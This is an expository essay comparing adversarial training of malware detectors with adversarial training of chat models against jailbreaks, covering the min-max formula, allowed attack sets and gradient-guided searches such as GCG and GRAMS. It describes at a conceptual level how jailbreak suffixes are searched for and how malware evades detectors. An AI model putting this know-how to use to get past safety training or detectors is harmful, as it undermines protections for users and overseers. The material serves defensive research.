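# Adversarial training of malware detectors as a precedent for language model robustness

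## Two classifiers of bad inputs and one training formula

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, a search procedure alters the examples to maximize the model's error, and the model trains on the altered examples. Researchers developed the method mostly on image classifiers. In 2018 a group at MIT applied it to a malware detector, a program that decides whether a file is malicious, and since 2023 others have applied it to the language models behind chat assistants.

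A photograph consists of brightness values that can be changed slightly. The inputs of malware detectors and chat models consist of separate symbols, which an attacker can add or swap but cannot change slightly. In this respect, adversarial training for malware detectors and for chat models resemble each other more than either resembles the earlier work on images. The malware work began about five years before the chat model work.

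### The detector and the chat model

For *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues at MIT collected Windows programs and listed all 22,761 system functions that appeared in any of them. A system function, or API call, is a routine that Windows offers to programs for jobs such as opening a file or a network connection. Each program then became a row of zeros and ones, one per function, with a 1 wherever the program contains a call to that function. The row doesn't record how often or in what order the program makes the calls.

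The labels came from VirusTotal, which runs a file past many commercial scanners. A file counted as benign only if no scanner flagged it, and as malicious only if more than half did. This keeps mislabelled files out, but it also removes files that only some scanners flagged, so the task is probably easier than the one a working antivirus product faces. A fairly small neural network (three hidden layers of 300 units) trained on this data classified 91.9% of the test files correctly. It flagged 8.2% of the benign programs and missed 8.1% of the malware.

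A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token, and it writes a reply by adding one token at a time. Language models aren't built as classifiers, but developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, which requires the models to sort inputs into those they should answer and those they should decline. Answering a request for bomb-making instructions corresponds to a malware detector classifying malware as clean. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get such an answer from a model that would otherwise refuse.

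Someone or something has to read a chat model's reply to tell whether the model complied with a request. For *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a second language model to judge whether a reply carries out the request. A failed attempt, such as a keylogger script that does not run, still counts against the model, because they wanted to measure its willingness separately from its competence.

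### Loss, gradients and access

Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the model is on a given example. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a file is malicious, a detector that gives "malicious" a probability of 95% has a loss of about 0.05, and one that gives it 30% has a loss of about 1.2. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the network. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training repeatedly uses the gradient to change the parameters by small amounts in the direction that reduces the loss.

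An attacker can use the same calculus but hold the parameters fixed and compute the slope with respect to the input, which shows what change to the input would raise the loss fastest. A chat model requires an extra step, because a token is only an entry number in a vocabulary and cannot be increased by a tiny amount. The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of real numbers that represents the token in all later computation, and the attacker can compute slopes with respect to those numbers.

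An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model that handled the original correctly now gets it wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. One gradient step on the pixels of each image reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, or build a substitute model and hope that attacks on it also work on the original. Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested their detector against white-box attacks. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) doubt that this is the right test for chat models, because someone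 who holds a model's parameters can train it to stop refusing and doesn't need clever prompts. They would treat white-box robustness as an aspiration and concentrate on the case where the parameters stay secret.

The evasion rate is the share of malicious files, altered or not, that a detector labels benign. For the undefended detector of Al-Dujaili and colleagues, it was 8.1% on unaltered malware. Four of the five attacks they tried raised it to 99.7%, so the detector caught only about a dozen of the 3,800 malicious test files. The fifth attack raised it to 41.7%.

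For language models, the corresponding figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. It is less objective than the evasion rate because it depends on how compliance is judged and on the experimental set-up. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how many tokens the model was allowed to write before its output was judged could shift the rate by up to 30% under the cruder scoring methods then in use. Success rates from papers with different set-ups are therefore weak evidence of which defence is better.

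### The min-max formula

Ordinary training chooses the parameters that make the average loss over the training data as small as possible. Adversarial training puts something else in the place of each example's loss: the largest loss that any permitted alteration of the example could cause. In symbols:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

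Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $L$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The allowed set $S(x)$ contains every altered version of $x$ that the attacker is assumed able to make. Mądry and colleagues gave the formula the form that both later fields adopted, though they trace problems of this type to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about minimizing the maximum risk in the 1940s.

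The "max" half is the inner search and the "min" half is the outer update. Suppose a detector uses three features, a malicious program has the row 1,0,0, and the attacker may add calls but not remove any. The allowed versions are 1,0,0, 1,1,0, 1,0,1 and 1,1,1. Say the detector gives these a probability of being malicious of 95%, 90%, 30% and 60% (the figures are invented). The losses are about 0.05, 0.11, 1.20 and 0.51. Ordinary training would use only the original row, whose loss of 0.05 leaves little to learn from this file. The inner search returns 1,0,1, which has the highest loss, and the outer update moves the parameters so that this version looks more malicious. Another version may then have the highest loss, so the search has to run again on the changed model.

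Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization, justifies updating on the worst version of an input as though it were an ordinary training example. If the loss changes smoothly with the parameters, the gradient at the worst input also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks violate the theorem's conditions in small ways, and the search finds only approximately worst inputs, but Mądry and colleagues saw the worst-case loss fall steadily in training. The theorem needs the loss to be smooth in the parameters, and these are real numbers whether the input is a photograph or a row of bits. The outer update should therefore still work with discrete inputs, and any trouble will come from the inner search.

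The formula also guarantees that if the worst-case loss is close to zero, no alteration in the allowed set fools the model, including alterations nobody has thought of yet. But this holds only for the true maximum. If the search returns 1,1,1 in the toy case and overlooks 1,0,1, the training loss is low even though 1,0,1 still fools the model.

The search was manageable for images. Any small change of pixel values gives another valid image, so the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps. When Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around the same image, it kept ending at nearly the same loss. Their digit classifier kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they ran. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% on attacked ones. They also tried training with a single gradient step, which needs less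 computation. With large alterations, the resulting networks learned to handle images altered that way but had no robustness to the multi-step attack.

### The same formula with bits and with tokens

Al-Dujaili and colleagues used almost the same formula, with $S(x)$ now a set of rows of zeros and ones that leave the program working. Their one change was to run the inner search only on malicious files and train on benign files as they are. They reasoned that someone who writes an honest program doesn't want it flagged as malware.

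The language-model version has the same lopsidedness, with altered harmful requests on one side and plain harmless ones on the other, but it departs from the formula in a second way. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, spell the difference out. In the image and malware cases the search looks for whatever makes the correct answer least likely. In the chat case it looks for the prompt that makes one particular harmful reply $\hat{y}$ most likely:

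$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x'\in S(x)} f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x')$$

where $f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x')$ is the probability that the model gives to the reply $\hat{y}$ after the prompt $x'$. The outer update then makes $\hat{y}$ less likely after $x^{*}$ and a refusal more likely. As far as $\hat{y}$ is concerned this is still a min-max problem. The refusal part simply uses whatever prompt the search has found, which need not be the one where the refusal is weakest. The promise shrinks accordingly, since a model that no permitted prompt can push towards one chosen harmful reply might still comply in other words.

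The formula carries over to discrete inputs, with some adjustment in the chat case, but the method may not, because it also needs a search good enough to approximate the "max". Jain and colleagues estimated that existing attacks on language models took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images, where a handful of gradient steps is enough. Nearly three years later, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still identifies the computation needed to find strong jailbreak prompts as the limit on adversarial training of language models. A weak search makes the training less effective and, if also used for testing, hides the problem.

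### 2018, 2023 and after

Earlier malware researchers had already altered files and retrained detectors on them. In 2018, Al-Dujaili and colleagues added the saddle-point (min-max) formulation, in which each training step searches for new alterations that evade the current network. Their best detector missed 5.9% of the malware altered by the same attack it had trained on, compared with 99.7% for the undefended detector.

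Adversarial training of language models began with poor results. In September 2023, Jain and colleagues mixed harmful prompts written by people into the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, and an automated attack still succeeded 95 to 96% of the time. This is weak evidence against adversarial training, for two reasons. They did not search for new attacks during training, which they judged computationally infeasible, and the two versions of the model they trained this way already complied with 94% and 89% of harmful requests without any attack.

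In February 2024 Mazeika and colleagues put a search inside the training loop. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of harmful prompts and repeatedly updates them against the current model with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses gradients to search for tokens to append to a prompt. It succeeded against the R2D2-trained model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, Meta's safety-trained chat model of the same size. These are two different models, and GCG is the attack that R2D2 trains on. Later in 2024 Xhonneux and colleagues moved the search from tokens to embeddings to reduce computation.

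Developers still use adversarial training. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind name it as the basic defence against jailbreaks, as it is against adversarial examples in other domains. They add that it is "not a silver bullet", and that after a decade and more than 9,000 papers it is still easy to find adversarial images for a classifier if one has its parameters. In *SecPO* (2026), researchers train a 27-billion-parameter model against prompt injections, which are hostile instructions planted in the material a model processes, and run 240 trials to find the best injection against the current checkpoint.

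*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI adversarially trained GPT-5.6, a production model, against a second model trained to carry out attacks. The researchers wanted an automated attacker because the usual collections of attacks are small, and models "quickly overfit to the specific attack patterns" in them while remaining vulnerable to adversaries who adapt. They write that robustness "remains far from solved".

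## What the attacker is allowed to change

The min-max formula does not define the allowed set, $S(x)$, so the defender must choose it before training starts. A low worst-case loss gives no evidence about robustness to changes outside that set. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the family of admissible attacks among the things a researcher must specify before measuring robustness, along with the inputs, the outputs and the attacker's goals.

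For photographs, researchers by convention let the attacker change each pixel value by up to a small fixed amount, such as 8 steps on a scale of 255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Position* (2025) that this limit is a stand-in for the picture still looking the same, because an attack that replaces a cat with a dog is of no interest. Real attackers can change a photograph in other ways, so robustness within the limit is necessary but not sufficient. Still, anyone can check whether an image stays within the limit, so researchers can compare defences. There is no obvious equivalent of a small change for a malware detector's row of bits or a language model's string of tokens, and the two fields replaced the pixel limit in different ways.

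### Malware: add features, never remove them

Al-Dujaili and colleagues let the attacker turn any 0 in a program's row into a 1, but never a 1 into a 0. In symbols:

$$S(x)=\{\bar{x}\in\{0,1\}^m \mid x\wedge\bar{x}=x\}$$

Here $m$ is the number of features, and $\wedge$ compares two rows position by position and gives 1 only where both have a 1. The condition holds exactly when $\bar{x}$ keeps every 1 that $x$ has.

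In their three-feature example, the program with the row 1,0,0 has four allowed versions, while a program with the row 0,1,1 has only two, itself and 1,1,1. The attacker can either add each absent feature or leave it out, so a program with $k$ of the $m$ features present has $2^{m-k}$ versions. With 22,761 features, a program that uses 100 of them has $2^{22{,}661}$ versions, or about $4\times10^{6{,}821}$. The definition does not limit how many features the attacker adds, and nearly all of these versions have more than 11,000 added calls.

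A search moves through such a set in steps, so the number of versions one step away matters more than the total. Here there are 22,661 versions one step away, one for each absent feature, and the detector is small enough that trying them all for one file is realistic.

### Prompts: three different sets

The set behind GCG comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attacker leaves the harmful request as it is and fills a fixed number of positions after it with any tokens at all:

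$$S_{\text{suffix}}(x)=\{x\oplus s \mid s\in\mathcal{V}^{m}\}$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, $m$ is now the number of added tokens, and $\oplus$ joins two sequences. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a suffix of 20 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes. Changing one token of the current suffix gives 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 candidates. Zou and colleagues call it "not feasible" to evaluate all of these candidates, since each evaluation runs a model with billions of parameters.

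The malware set is vastly larger in total, but it has about 28 times fewer choices at each step, and each choice takes far less computation to check. Both sets are too large to enumerate, so their sizes are little help in judging which search is harder.

A second kind of attacker rewrites the request, for instance as a scene in a story or with a persuasive reason attached. *MIXAT* (2025) describes a training method that uses such rewrites, and denotes the set of all rephrasings of a request $x$ by $\mathcal{R}(x)$. It gives no rule for deciding what belongs to the set, so the members can't be counted. In practice, the set consists of whatever a generator produces. *MIXAT* uses PAP, a method that rewrites requests according to a list of predefined strategies.

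Xhonneux and colleagues left text behind and defined their set on embeddings. Each token's embedding may move in any direction, up to a distance $\epsilon$:

$$S_{\text{ball}}(x)=\{E(x)+\delta \mid \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon\ \text{for every token } i\}$$

$E(x)$ is the list of embeddings for the prompt and $\delta_i$ is the shift of token $i$. The limit $\epsilon$ is 0.05 to 0.1 times the average size of the model's embeddings, depending on the model. Attacks on photographs are limited in the same way, but a shifted embedding generally doesn't correspond to any token, so almost no point in the ball is a prompt that anyone could type.

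Every point in the ball also has the same number of tokens as the original request. A request with a 20-token suffix therefore lies outside the ball, however large $\epsilon$ is. If training on the ball protects a model against suffixes, the protection must come from how the network generalizes, because the formula's guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Whether the label survives the change

The outer update trains on the altered input with the original label, which makes sense only if that label is still correct for every input in the allowed set.

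For malware, the premise is that adding calls to a program doesn't change what it already does. A program that stole passwords still steals them, so the label "malicious" stays correct for all $4\times10^{6{,}821}$ versions without anyone inspecting them.

Nothing comparable holds for a rewritten request. "How do I get into a locked car?" can become "How do thieves get into locked cars?" and then "How do I stop thieves getting into my car?". At some point the request stops being one that a model should refuse, but nobody has a rule for identifying that point. A suffix can also cancel the request before it while leaving every word of that request in place. Zou and colleagues noticed that if the search aims only for a reply that opens willingly, it may settle on a suffix like "Nevermind, tell me a joke". They dealt with this by aiming for an opening that repeats the request, such as a promise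 to explain how to build a bomb. This steers the search away from such suffixes, but the set of allowed changes still includes them.

Earlier attacks on text classifiers did follow some rules. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury et al., 2019) describes one attack that could only swap characters for similar-looking ones and words for others of similar meaning, as measured by word vectors. Its designers also kept the number of edits low and asked people whether the results looked plausible. These rules are a rough way to preserve the text's meaning, much as the pixel limit is a rough way to preserve an image's appearance.

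Rando and colleagues argue that no meaningful limit of this kind exists for jailbreaks. An altered photograph has to stay close to the original because the correct answer depends on the input. A chat model should never produce harmful text, whatever the prompt, so any input may count as an attack. Rando and colleagues recognize that this definition is too broad, since it would include a prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful passage from the prompt itself, which reveals no new weakness. They conclude that there is no universal standard for which prompts count as valid attacks.

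The argument is sound for testing, where a judge can read the reply and ignore how the prompt was produced. It doesn't settle the matter for training, because the outer update pushes the model to refuse whatever prompt the search returned. If the search or the rewriting has drifted to a harmless request, the model learns to refuse it. So a defender who trains on rephrasings needs the membership rule, even though a tester doesn't.

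### The order among malware rows

The malware set's structure makes it easier to reason about than its size suggests. One row is "above" another if it has all of the other's features and possibly more. A program's allowed set is its own row and every row above it.

By definition, the row with every feature present (1,1,1 in the three-feature example) is in the allowed set of every malicious file. If one malicious program has all the features of another, its allowed set lies entirely within the other's, so a detector that withstands every allowed change to the program with fewer features also withstands every allowed change to the one with more. Programs with few calls are therefore the harder ones for a detector to handle.

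The formula can also contradict itself. If an honest program uses every function that some malicious program uses, plus a few others, its row lies inside the malicious program's allowed set. The formula then requires the detector to call that row malicious, but the honest program is labeled benign, and training cannot satisfy both requirements. The three-feature example shows how easily this could happen, since the allowed set of a malicious program at 1,0,0 contains half of all possible rows.

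If adding a feature can never lower a detector's score, an attacker who can only add features cannot improve on the original feature vector, so the defender can skip the search for the attacker's best modification.

Prompts can also be ordered, by placing one above another if it continues it, but whether a request is harmful does not follow that order. "Which wild mushrooms are poisonous?" is a reasonable question. It stays reasonable if the user adds "I want to keep them out of the soup" and becomes alarming if the user adds "I want to put them in his soup". A further sentence could make the request harmless again, for instance by explaining that this is the plot of a detective novel, but that explanation could be false. A malware defender can assume that adding calls to a malicious program leaves it malicious, but a defender cannot reliably infer whether a prompt is harmful from a longer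 or shorter version of it.

### Rows that are not programs, and programs outside the set

The guarantee for malware covers changes to rows of features, but attackers distribute programs. *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) reports on a public contest that used the same 22,761 features and the same addition-only rule. Entrants in its attack track changed zeros to ones in the rows of 3,800 malicious files. The organizers banned changing ones to zeros because they had no source code for the files and so could not tell whether removing a call would break the program. This is a good reason for a contest rule, but an attacker who wrote the malware has the source code, and can remove a call, replace it with another and run the program to see if it still works.

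Pierazzi and colleagues work out what lies between the rows, which they call the feature space, and the actual programs, which they call the problem space. A program determines its row, but the mapping does not run backwards. Many programs share one row, and an altered row may belong to no working program at all. They set four conditions for a real attack:

- The attacker must have a way of making the change to the program itself.
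- The program must still do its job.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs.

No procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave identically. Researchers therefore either test the altered program on examples or make only changes that are guaranteed to preserve its behaviour, such as adding code that never executes. A jailbreak writer has no equivalent way to guarantee that a reworded request keeps its meaning.

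Adding a call can also add other features, because the call needs valid parameters and the code that supplies them may use further functions, each with its own feature. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. They put the program at a different row from the one the attacker aimed for, and may make it look more or less malicious.

They also prove that an attacker can succeed with a real program only if some altered row within the feature-space limits fools the classifier, and that such a row is enough if the attacker knows how to make every allowed change to a row in an actual program. That condition holds for pixels but usually not for software. By the first result, a detector that withstood the whole addition-only set would withstand every real program that an attacker could create by adding features. Rows that match no program may waste training effort and reduce accuracy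 somewhat, but they don't weaken this guarantee.

They then tested whether additions to real programs are enough to evade detection in practice, using about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. Their target was DREBIN, a linear classifier that reads an app as a list of components present or absent, such as permissions and web addresses. They found the features that DREBIN treated as the strongest signs of a benign app, took working pieces of code containing those features from real benign apps, and inserted the code into malware. They placed each piece behind a condition that is always false when the app runs, but that an analyst's tools have difficulty recognizing as such. They also checked that the altered apps installed and started on an emulator.

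The attack produced an evasive version of every malicious app that DREBIN had caught, except those on which the transplant software crashed. It did the same against Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app. The attacker knew the classifier completely. Even so, on Android at least, enough of the addition-only set corresponds to real programs for an attacker to defeat a classifier, so the set is not an artefact of the bit representation.

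The experiment is also evidence against shrinking the set of allowed changes. Pierazzi and colleagues note that Grosse and colleagues' earlier Android attack stopped at 20 added features. The same cap on the Windows rows would leave about $5\times10^{68}$ versions of a 100-feature program, fewer than there are 20-token suffixes. But evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 changed features on average, and the transplants supplied them with little extra effort, so such a cap would have made Sec-SVM look safer than it was.

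The more serious gap is that some real programs lie outside the addition-only set. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that one could do the transplant in reverse and insert the malicious code into a benign app. The result would have the features of the inserted code but could lack others from the original malware, which would put its row outside the set. They didn't try this because it requires a dataset with the malicious lines marked, but a malware author already knows which lines those are. Obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide what it does, both adds and removes features, but antivirus companies often flag files merely for using it.

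For prompts, the gap between the set and real inputs is nearly all of this second kind. A user can send every suffix in the set as it stands, with minor exceptions where the model's software would split the typed text into different tokens. But the set leaves out most of what attackers do. Rando and colleagues mention role-play, social engineering, conversations over many turns, very long prompts and random variations of the same text. An attacker who has the model's parameters can also retrain it or delete parts of it. He doesn't need the model to stay good at anything else, whereas a malware author gains nothing by evading the detector if the program stops working.

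## Searching a discrete space with gradients as a guide

An allowed set of $2^{22{,}661}$ rows or $10^{90}$ suffixes is too large to check in full, so the inner search uses gradients to help choose which members to evaluate. One backward pass through the network gives a slope for every feature in a row, or for every possible token at every position in a suffix, and takes about as much computation as two or three ordinary evaluations. Testing each feature or token change separately would take tens or hundreds of thousands of evaluations.

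A slope only describes a very small step, though, and the smallest step an attacker can take here is a whole bit or a whole token. If the attacker changes the input $x$ by $d$, the gradient gives the estimate

$$L(x+d)\approx L(x)+\sum_j d_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}$$

For a photograph under the usual limit, each $d_j$ is at most 8/255 of the pixel's range, and the estimate is a fairly good guide. A bit can only change by its whole range, so its $d_j$ is 1. The malware detector of Al-Dujaili and colleagues uses ReLU hidden units, which output zero until their input passes a threshold. A unit that is off at the current row contributes nothing to the gradient, even if adding one more call would switch it on.

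A small invented example shows the damage this can do. Suppose a malicious program lacks two features, $a$ and $b$, and adding them changes the detector's loss by

$$\Delta L(a,b)=-0.2a-0.2b+ab$$

The first feature might be a call that downloads a file and the second a call that checks a digital signature. Either one alone makes the program look slightly more suspicious, so the loss falls by 0.2. Together they make the program resemble an ordinary software updater, and the loss rises by 0.6. At the unaltered program both slopes are −0.2, so the gradient predicts that adding both features will lower the loss by 0.4. The prediction leaves out the $ab$ term, which has no effect until both features are present. A search that tries one feature at a time, and keeps it only if the loss rises, rejects both and returns the unaltered program as the version with the highest loss.

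The result of the search depends on where it starts. If $a$ and $b$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the slope for $a$ is $b-0.2$ and the slope for $b$ is $a-0.2$. A search that moves both values in small equal steps, each in the direction of its slope, reaches $a=b=1$ from any point where $a+b$ exceeds 0.4, which is true of 92% of the possible starting points. A search that starts at $a=b=0$ stays there. Al-Dujaili and colleagues started all their searches at the unaltered program and left the effect of other starting points to future work.

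### Gradient steps followed by rounding

Al-Dujaili and colleagues wrote four searches for their malware detector. Each takes 50 steps, and they trained a separate detector with each one.

Two of the searches use a relaxation, treating the bits as numbers that can take any value between 0 and 1. A value such as 0.4 doesn't correspond to any real program, but the network accepts it as an input and has a gradient there. dFGSM takes its name from the fast gradient sign method, an attack on image classifiers. At each step it computes the slope of the loss for every feature and moves the feature by 0.02, up if the slope is positive and down if it is negative, while keeping it between 0 and 1. After fifty steps, a feature whose slope stays positive has gone from 0 to 1, and one whose slope changes sign ends up in between. Because only the sign of the slope matters, a feature that barely affects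 the loss moves as far as one that affects it a lot.

After its last step, dFGSM rounds every feature above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, to 1 and the rest to 0. It then sets the original program's calls back to 1, which keeps the result in the allowed set. It returns the rounded row if its loss is higher than the original program's. This is the only altered row whose true loss dFGSM checks. The 50 steps before rounding compute gradients, mostly at points with fractional values, which are not valid rows.

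rFGSM takes the same steps but draws a separate random threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature, so a feature that ended at 0.3 becomes 1 in 30% of draws. Suppose the two invented features both end at 0.6. Random rounding adds both of them 36% of the time, one of them 48% of the time and neither 16% of the time. The average change in loss is 0.12, which happens to be the loss change at the relaxed point as well, but no real row has that value. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have added both every time and gained the full 0.6.

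So random rounding can make a single search worse, but it helps over a whole training run. Similar relaxed points yield different rows in different epochs (passes through the training data), so the detector trains on more distinct rows.

### Flipping whole bits

Bit gradient ascent, or BGA, moves only between rows of zeros and ones. At each step it flips every bit whose predicted gain in loss, based on the gradient, is at least the root mean square of all the slopes, an average that gives more weight to large values. With slopes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the root mean square is about 0.54, so only the third bit flips. BGA can remove features it added earlier, but not the program's original features. After 50 steps it returns the row with the highest true loss among those it visited.

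Bit coordinate ascent (BCA) flips only one bit per step, the one with the largest predicted gain, and also returns the best row it visited. It flips a bit even when every predicted gain is negative. This lets it solve the two-feature example, where BGA, dFGSM and rFGSM all stay at the unaltered program because both slopes are negative. BCA adds one feature, which lowers the loss by 0.2 but raises the other feature's slope to 0.8, so BCA adds that one too. In a real row with more than 22,000 absent features, BCA would first work through all the features with better slopes, and it has only 50 steps.

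BCA was the only attack that failed to get nearly all the malware past the undefended detector. It can add at most 50 calls, but Verwer and colleagues report that reaching a local optimum, a row that no single flip improves, sometimes takes hundreds of flips.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues also measured how much of the allowed set each search explored during training. They counted the distinct malicious rows that each detector saw and divided by the number of original malware files. They kept the count with a Bloom filter, a compact, approximate record of the rows already seen. Ordinary training scores 1.0 by definition. BCA also scored 1.0, dFGSM 2.6, BGA 3.5 and rFGSM 4.0. BCA must therefore have returned either the unaltered file or the same altered version nearly every time.

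They take high values as a sign that training explored more of the allowed set, and they expect such detectors to be more robust. Across their six detectors, higher values did go with greater robustness, but six is a small sample, and the ratio is better read as a measure of variety than of coverage. Training ran for 150 epochs, so the detector could have seen up to 150 versions of each file. The best search produced about four per file, while a program with 100 calls has $2^{22{,}661}$ allowed versions.

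### GRAMS: many bits at once, checked against the true loss

Verwer and colleagues object to both kinds of search. The loss at a relaxed point can poorly approximate the loss at the binary vector it rounds to, and flipping one bit at a time makes slow progress when there are thousands of features. A more thorough search would compute the true loss of every possible single flip at each step and take the best, but making 300 flips this way would require almost 7 million evaluations for one file.

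Their own search, GRAMS (Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-bit Search), uses the gradient only to rank the bits:

1. Compute the gradient at the current row and set the slopes of the program's original features to zero, so that the search cannot remove them.
2. Flip the $k$ bits with the largest absolute slopes. At the start, $k$ is 8.
3. Compute the true loss of the new row.
4. If the loss went up, keep the new row and double $k$. If it did not, go back to the old row and halve $k$.
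5. Stop when a single flip has failed and $k$ would drop below 1.

If the first four attempts succeed and never touch the same bit twice, GRAMS has added 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 120 calls, which would take BCA 120 steps. If the next attempt, with 128 bits, fails, the search tries 64, then 32, and so on, to find a step small enough for the gradient's ranking to be useful again. This doubling and halving replaces a fixed number of steps and means that GRAMS never accepts a worse row.

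GRAMS stops on a row when the single top-ranked flip fails. That doesn't show that every other single flip would fail too, because the search hasn't tried any of them separately, and there may be more than 22,000.

Whether GRAMS would solve the two-feature example depends on whether it follows the paper's text or its pseudocode. In the text, it flips the bits with the largest absolute slopes, whatever their sign, so it would add both features at once, measure a gain of 0.6 and keep them. The pseudocode instead adds the sign of each slope to the bit, which would turn a 0 with a slope of −0.2 into −1. No row contains −1, and if the program ignores such moves, GRAMS also stays at the unaltered row.

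Verwer and colleagues also tried two ways to continue the search from a row where GRAMS had stopped. The first, random jumps, multiplies the slopes by random numbers and flips between 1 and 20 of the top bits, repeating this until ten attempts in a row bring no improvement, then runs GRAMS again. The second restarts the search ten times from artificial rows that look like benign programs. To make these rows, they estimated how often each call appears in benign files, drew 20,000 random rows with those frequencies, and kept the 3,800 that at least three out of five adversarially trained detectors labelled benign. Restarts from purely random rows gave poor results. The benign restarts made the strongest attack against most of the detectors they tested, but were so slow that training completed only 30 epochs, compared with 50 for the other methods. The attack with benign restarts won the contest's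 attack track, and a detector trained with random jumps tied for first place in the defence track.

### From HotFlip to GCG

A suffix can also be represented as a row of bits. Each position has one bit per vocabulary token, set to 1 for the token in use and 0 for all others. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix becomes a row of 640,000 bits. Replacing a token turns off one bit at that position and turns on another. The gradient with respect to these bits estimates the effect of every possible replacement at once, just as the malware gradient does for every possible call.

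The estimate is less accurate for tokens than for calls, because replacing a token moves the embedding at that position all the way to the new token's embedding. The slope at the old embedding is a poor guide to the loss that far away.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *An Open Framework for Unifying and Advancing Discrete Text Optimization*, trace the use of gradients to replace tokens back to HotFlip, an attack on text classifiers published in 2018, the same year as the bit searches of Al-Dujaili and colleagues. AutoPrompt followed in 2020 and GCG in 2023.

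GCG, as Zou and colleagues describe it, minimizes the negative log-probability of a chosen compliant opening. At each step it takes these actions:

1. Compute the gradient for all the bits of the suffix.
2. For each position, shortlist the tokens whose slopes promise the largest drop in the loss.
3. Draw a random sample of single-token replacements from the shortlists, typically 512.
4. Compute the true loss of each sampled suffix.
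5. Move to the one with the lowest loss.

Like GRAMS, GCG uses the gradient to propose changes and the true loss to choose among them. GRAMS adjusts the size of the step, because one proposal may flip hundreds of bits and the search checks only that proposal. GCG changes one token at a time but compares 512 proposals before each change, which suits a crude gradient because a bad suggestion wastes only one of the 512 evaluations. GCG also moves to its best candidate even if every candidate is worse than the current suffix, as BCA does, so unlike GRAMS it can pass through a bad suffix on the way to a better one.

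Small differences between these searches have large effects. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG samples across all positions. With the same number of evaluations per step, GCG got a model to produce an exact target string in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%. PEZ and GBDA, which relax the tokens into continuous quantities, produced no exact matches.

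That last result contrasts with the malware results, where rFGSM, a relaxation followed by rounding, produced the most robust of Al-Dujaili and colleagues' detectors. A likely reason is that rounding can move a token farther than a bit. A relaxed bit lies between two nearby valid values, but a relaxed token may be far from all 32,000 embeddings.

### What a search costs

Running GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step takes 256,000 evaluations. Jain and colleagues report 513,000 evaluations for the attack over two models, or 513 per step for each model, which matches 512 candidates plus one pass for the gradient. Even a full run evaluates fewer suffixes than there are single-token changes to the starting suffix.

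The malware searches take 50 steps on a network with about 7 million weights. If a forward pass through the detector takes two operations per weight and a backward pass twice as many, the whole search takes about $2\times10^{9}$ operations. Ben-Tov and Sharif estimate that one GCG run on current models of 8 to 26 billion parameters takes roughly $3\times10^{17}$, which is around 100 million times as many.

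That difference determines how a defender can train. Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained on 11,400 malicious files for 150 epochs, so each detector required 1.7 million complete searches. They ran all their experiments on one consumer graphics card. According to Mazeika and colleagues, one GCG search against a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, 1.7 million searches would take 65 years on one A100.

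Jain and colleagues did not search for new attacks during training because the search takes so much compute. They called large-scale adversarial training "unappealing" because pre-training already required so much compute and the less compute-intensive text optimizers of 2023 were too weak to attack chat models.

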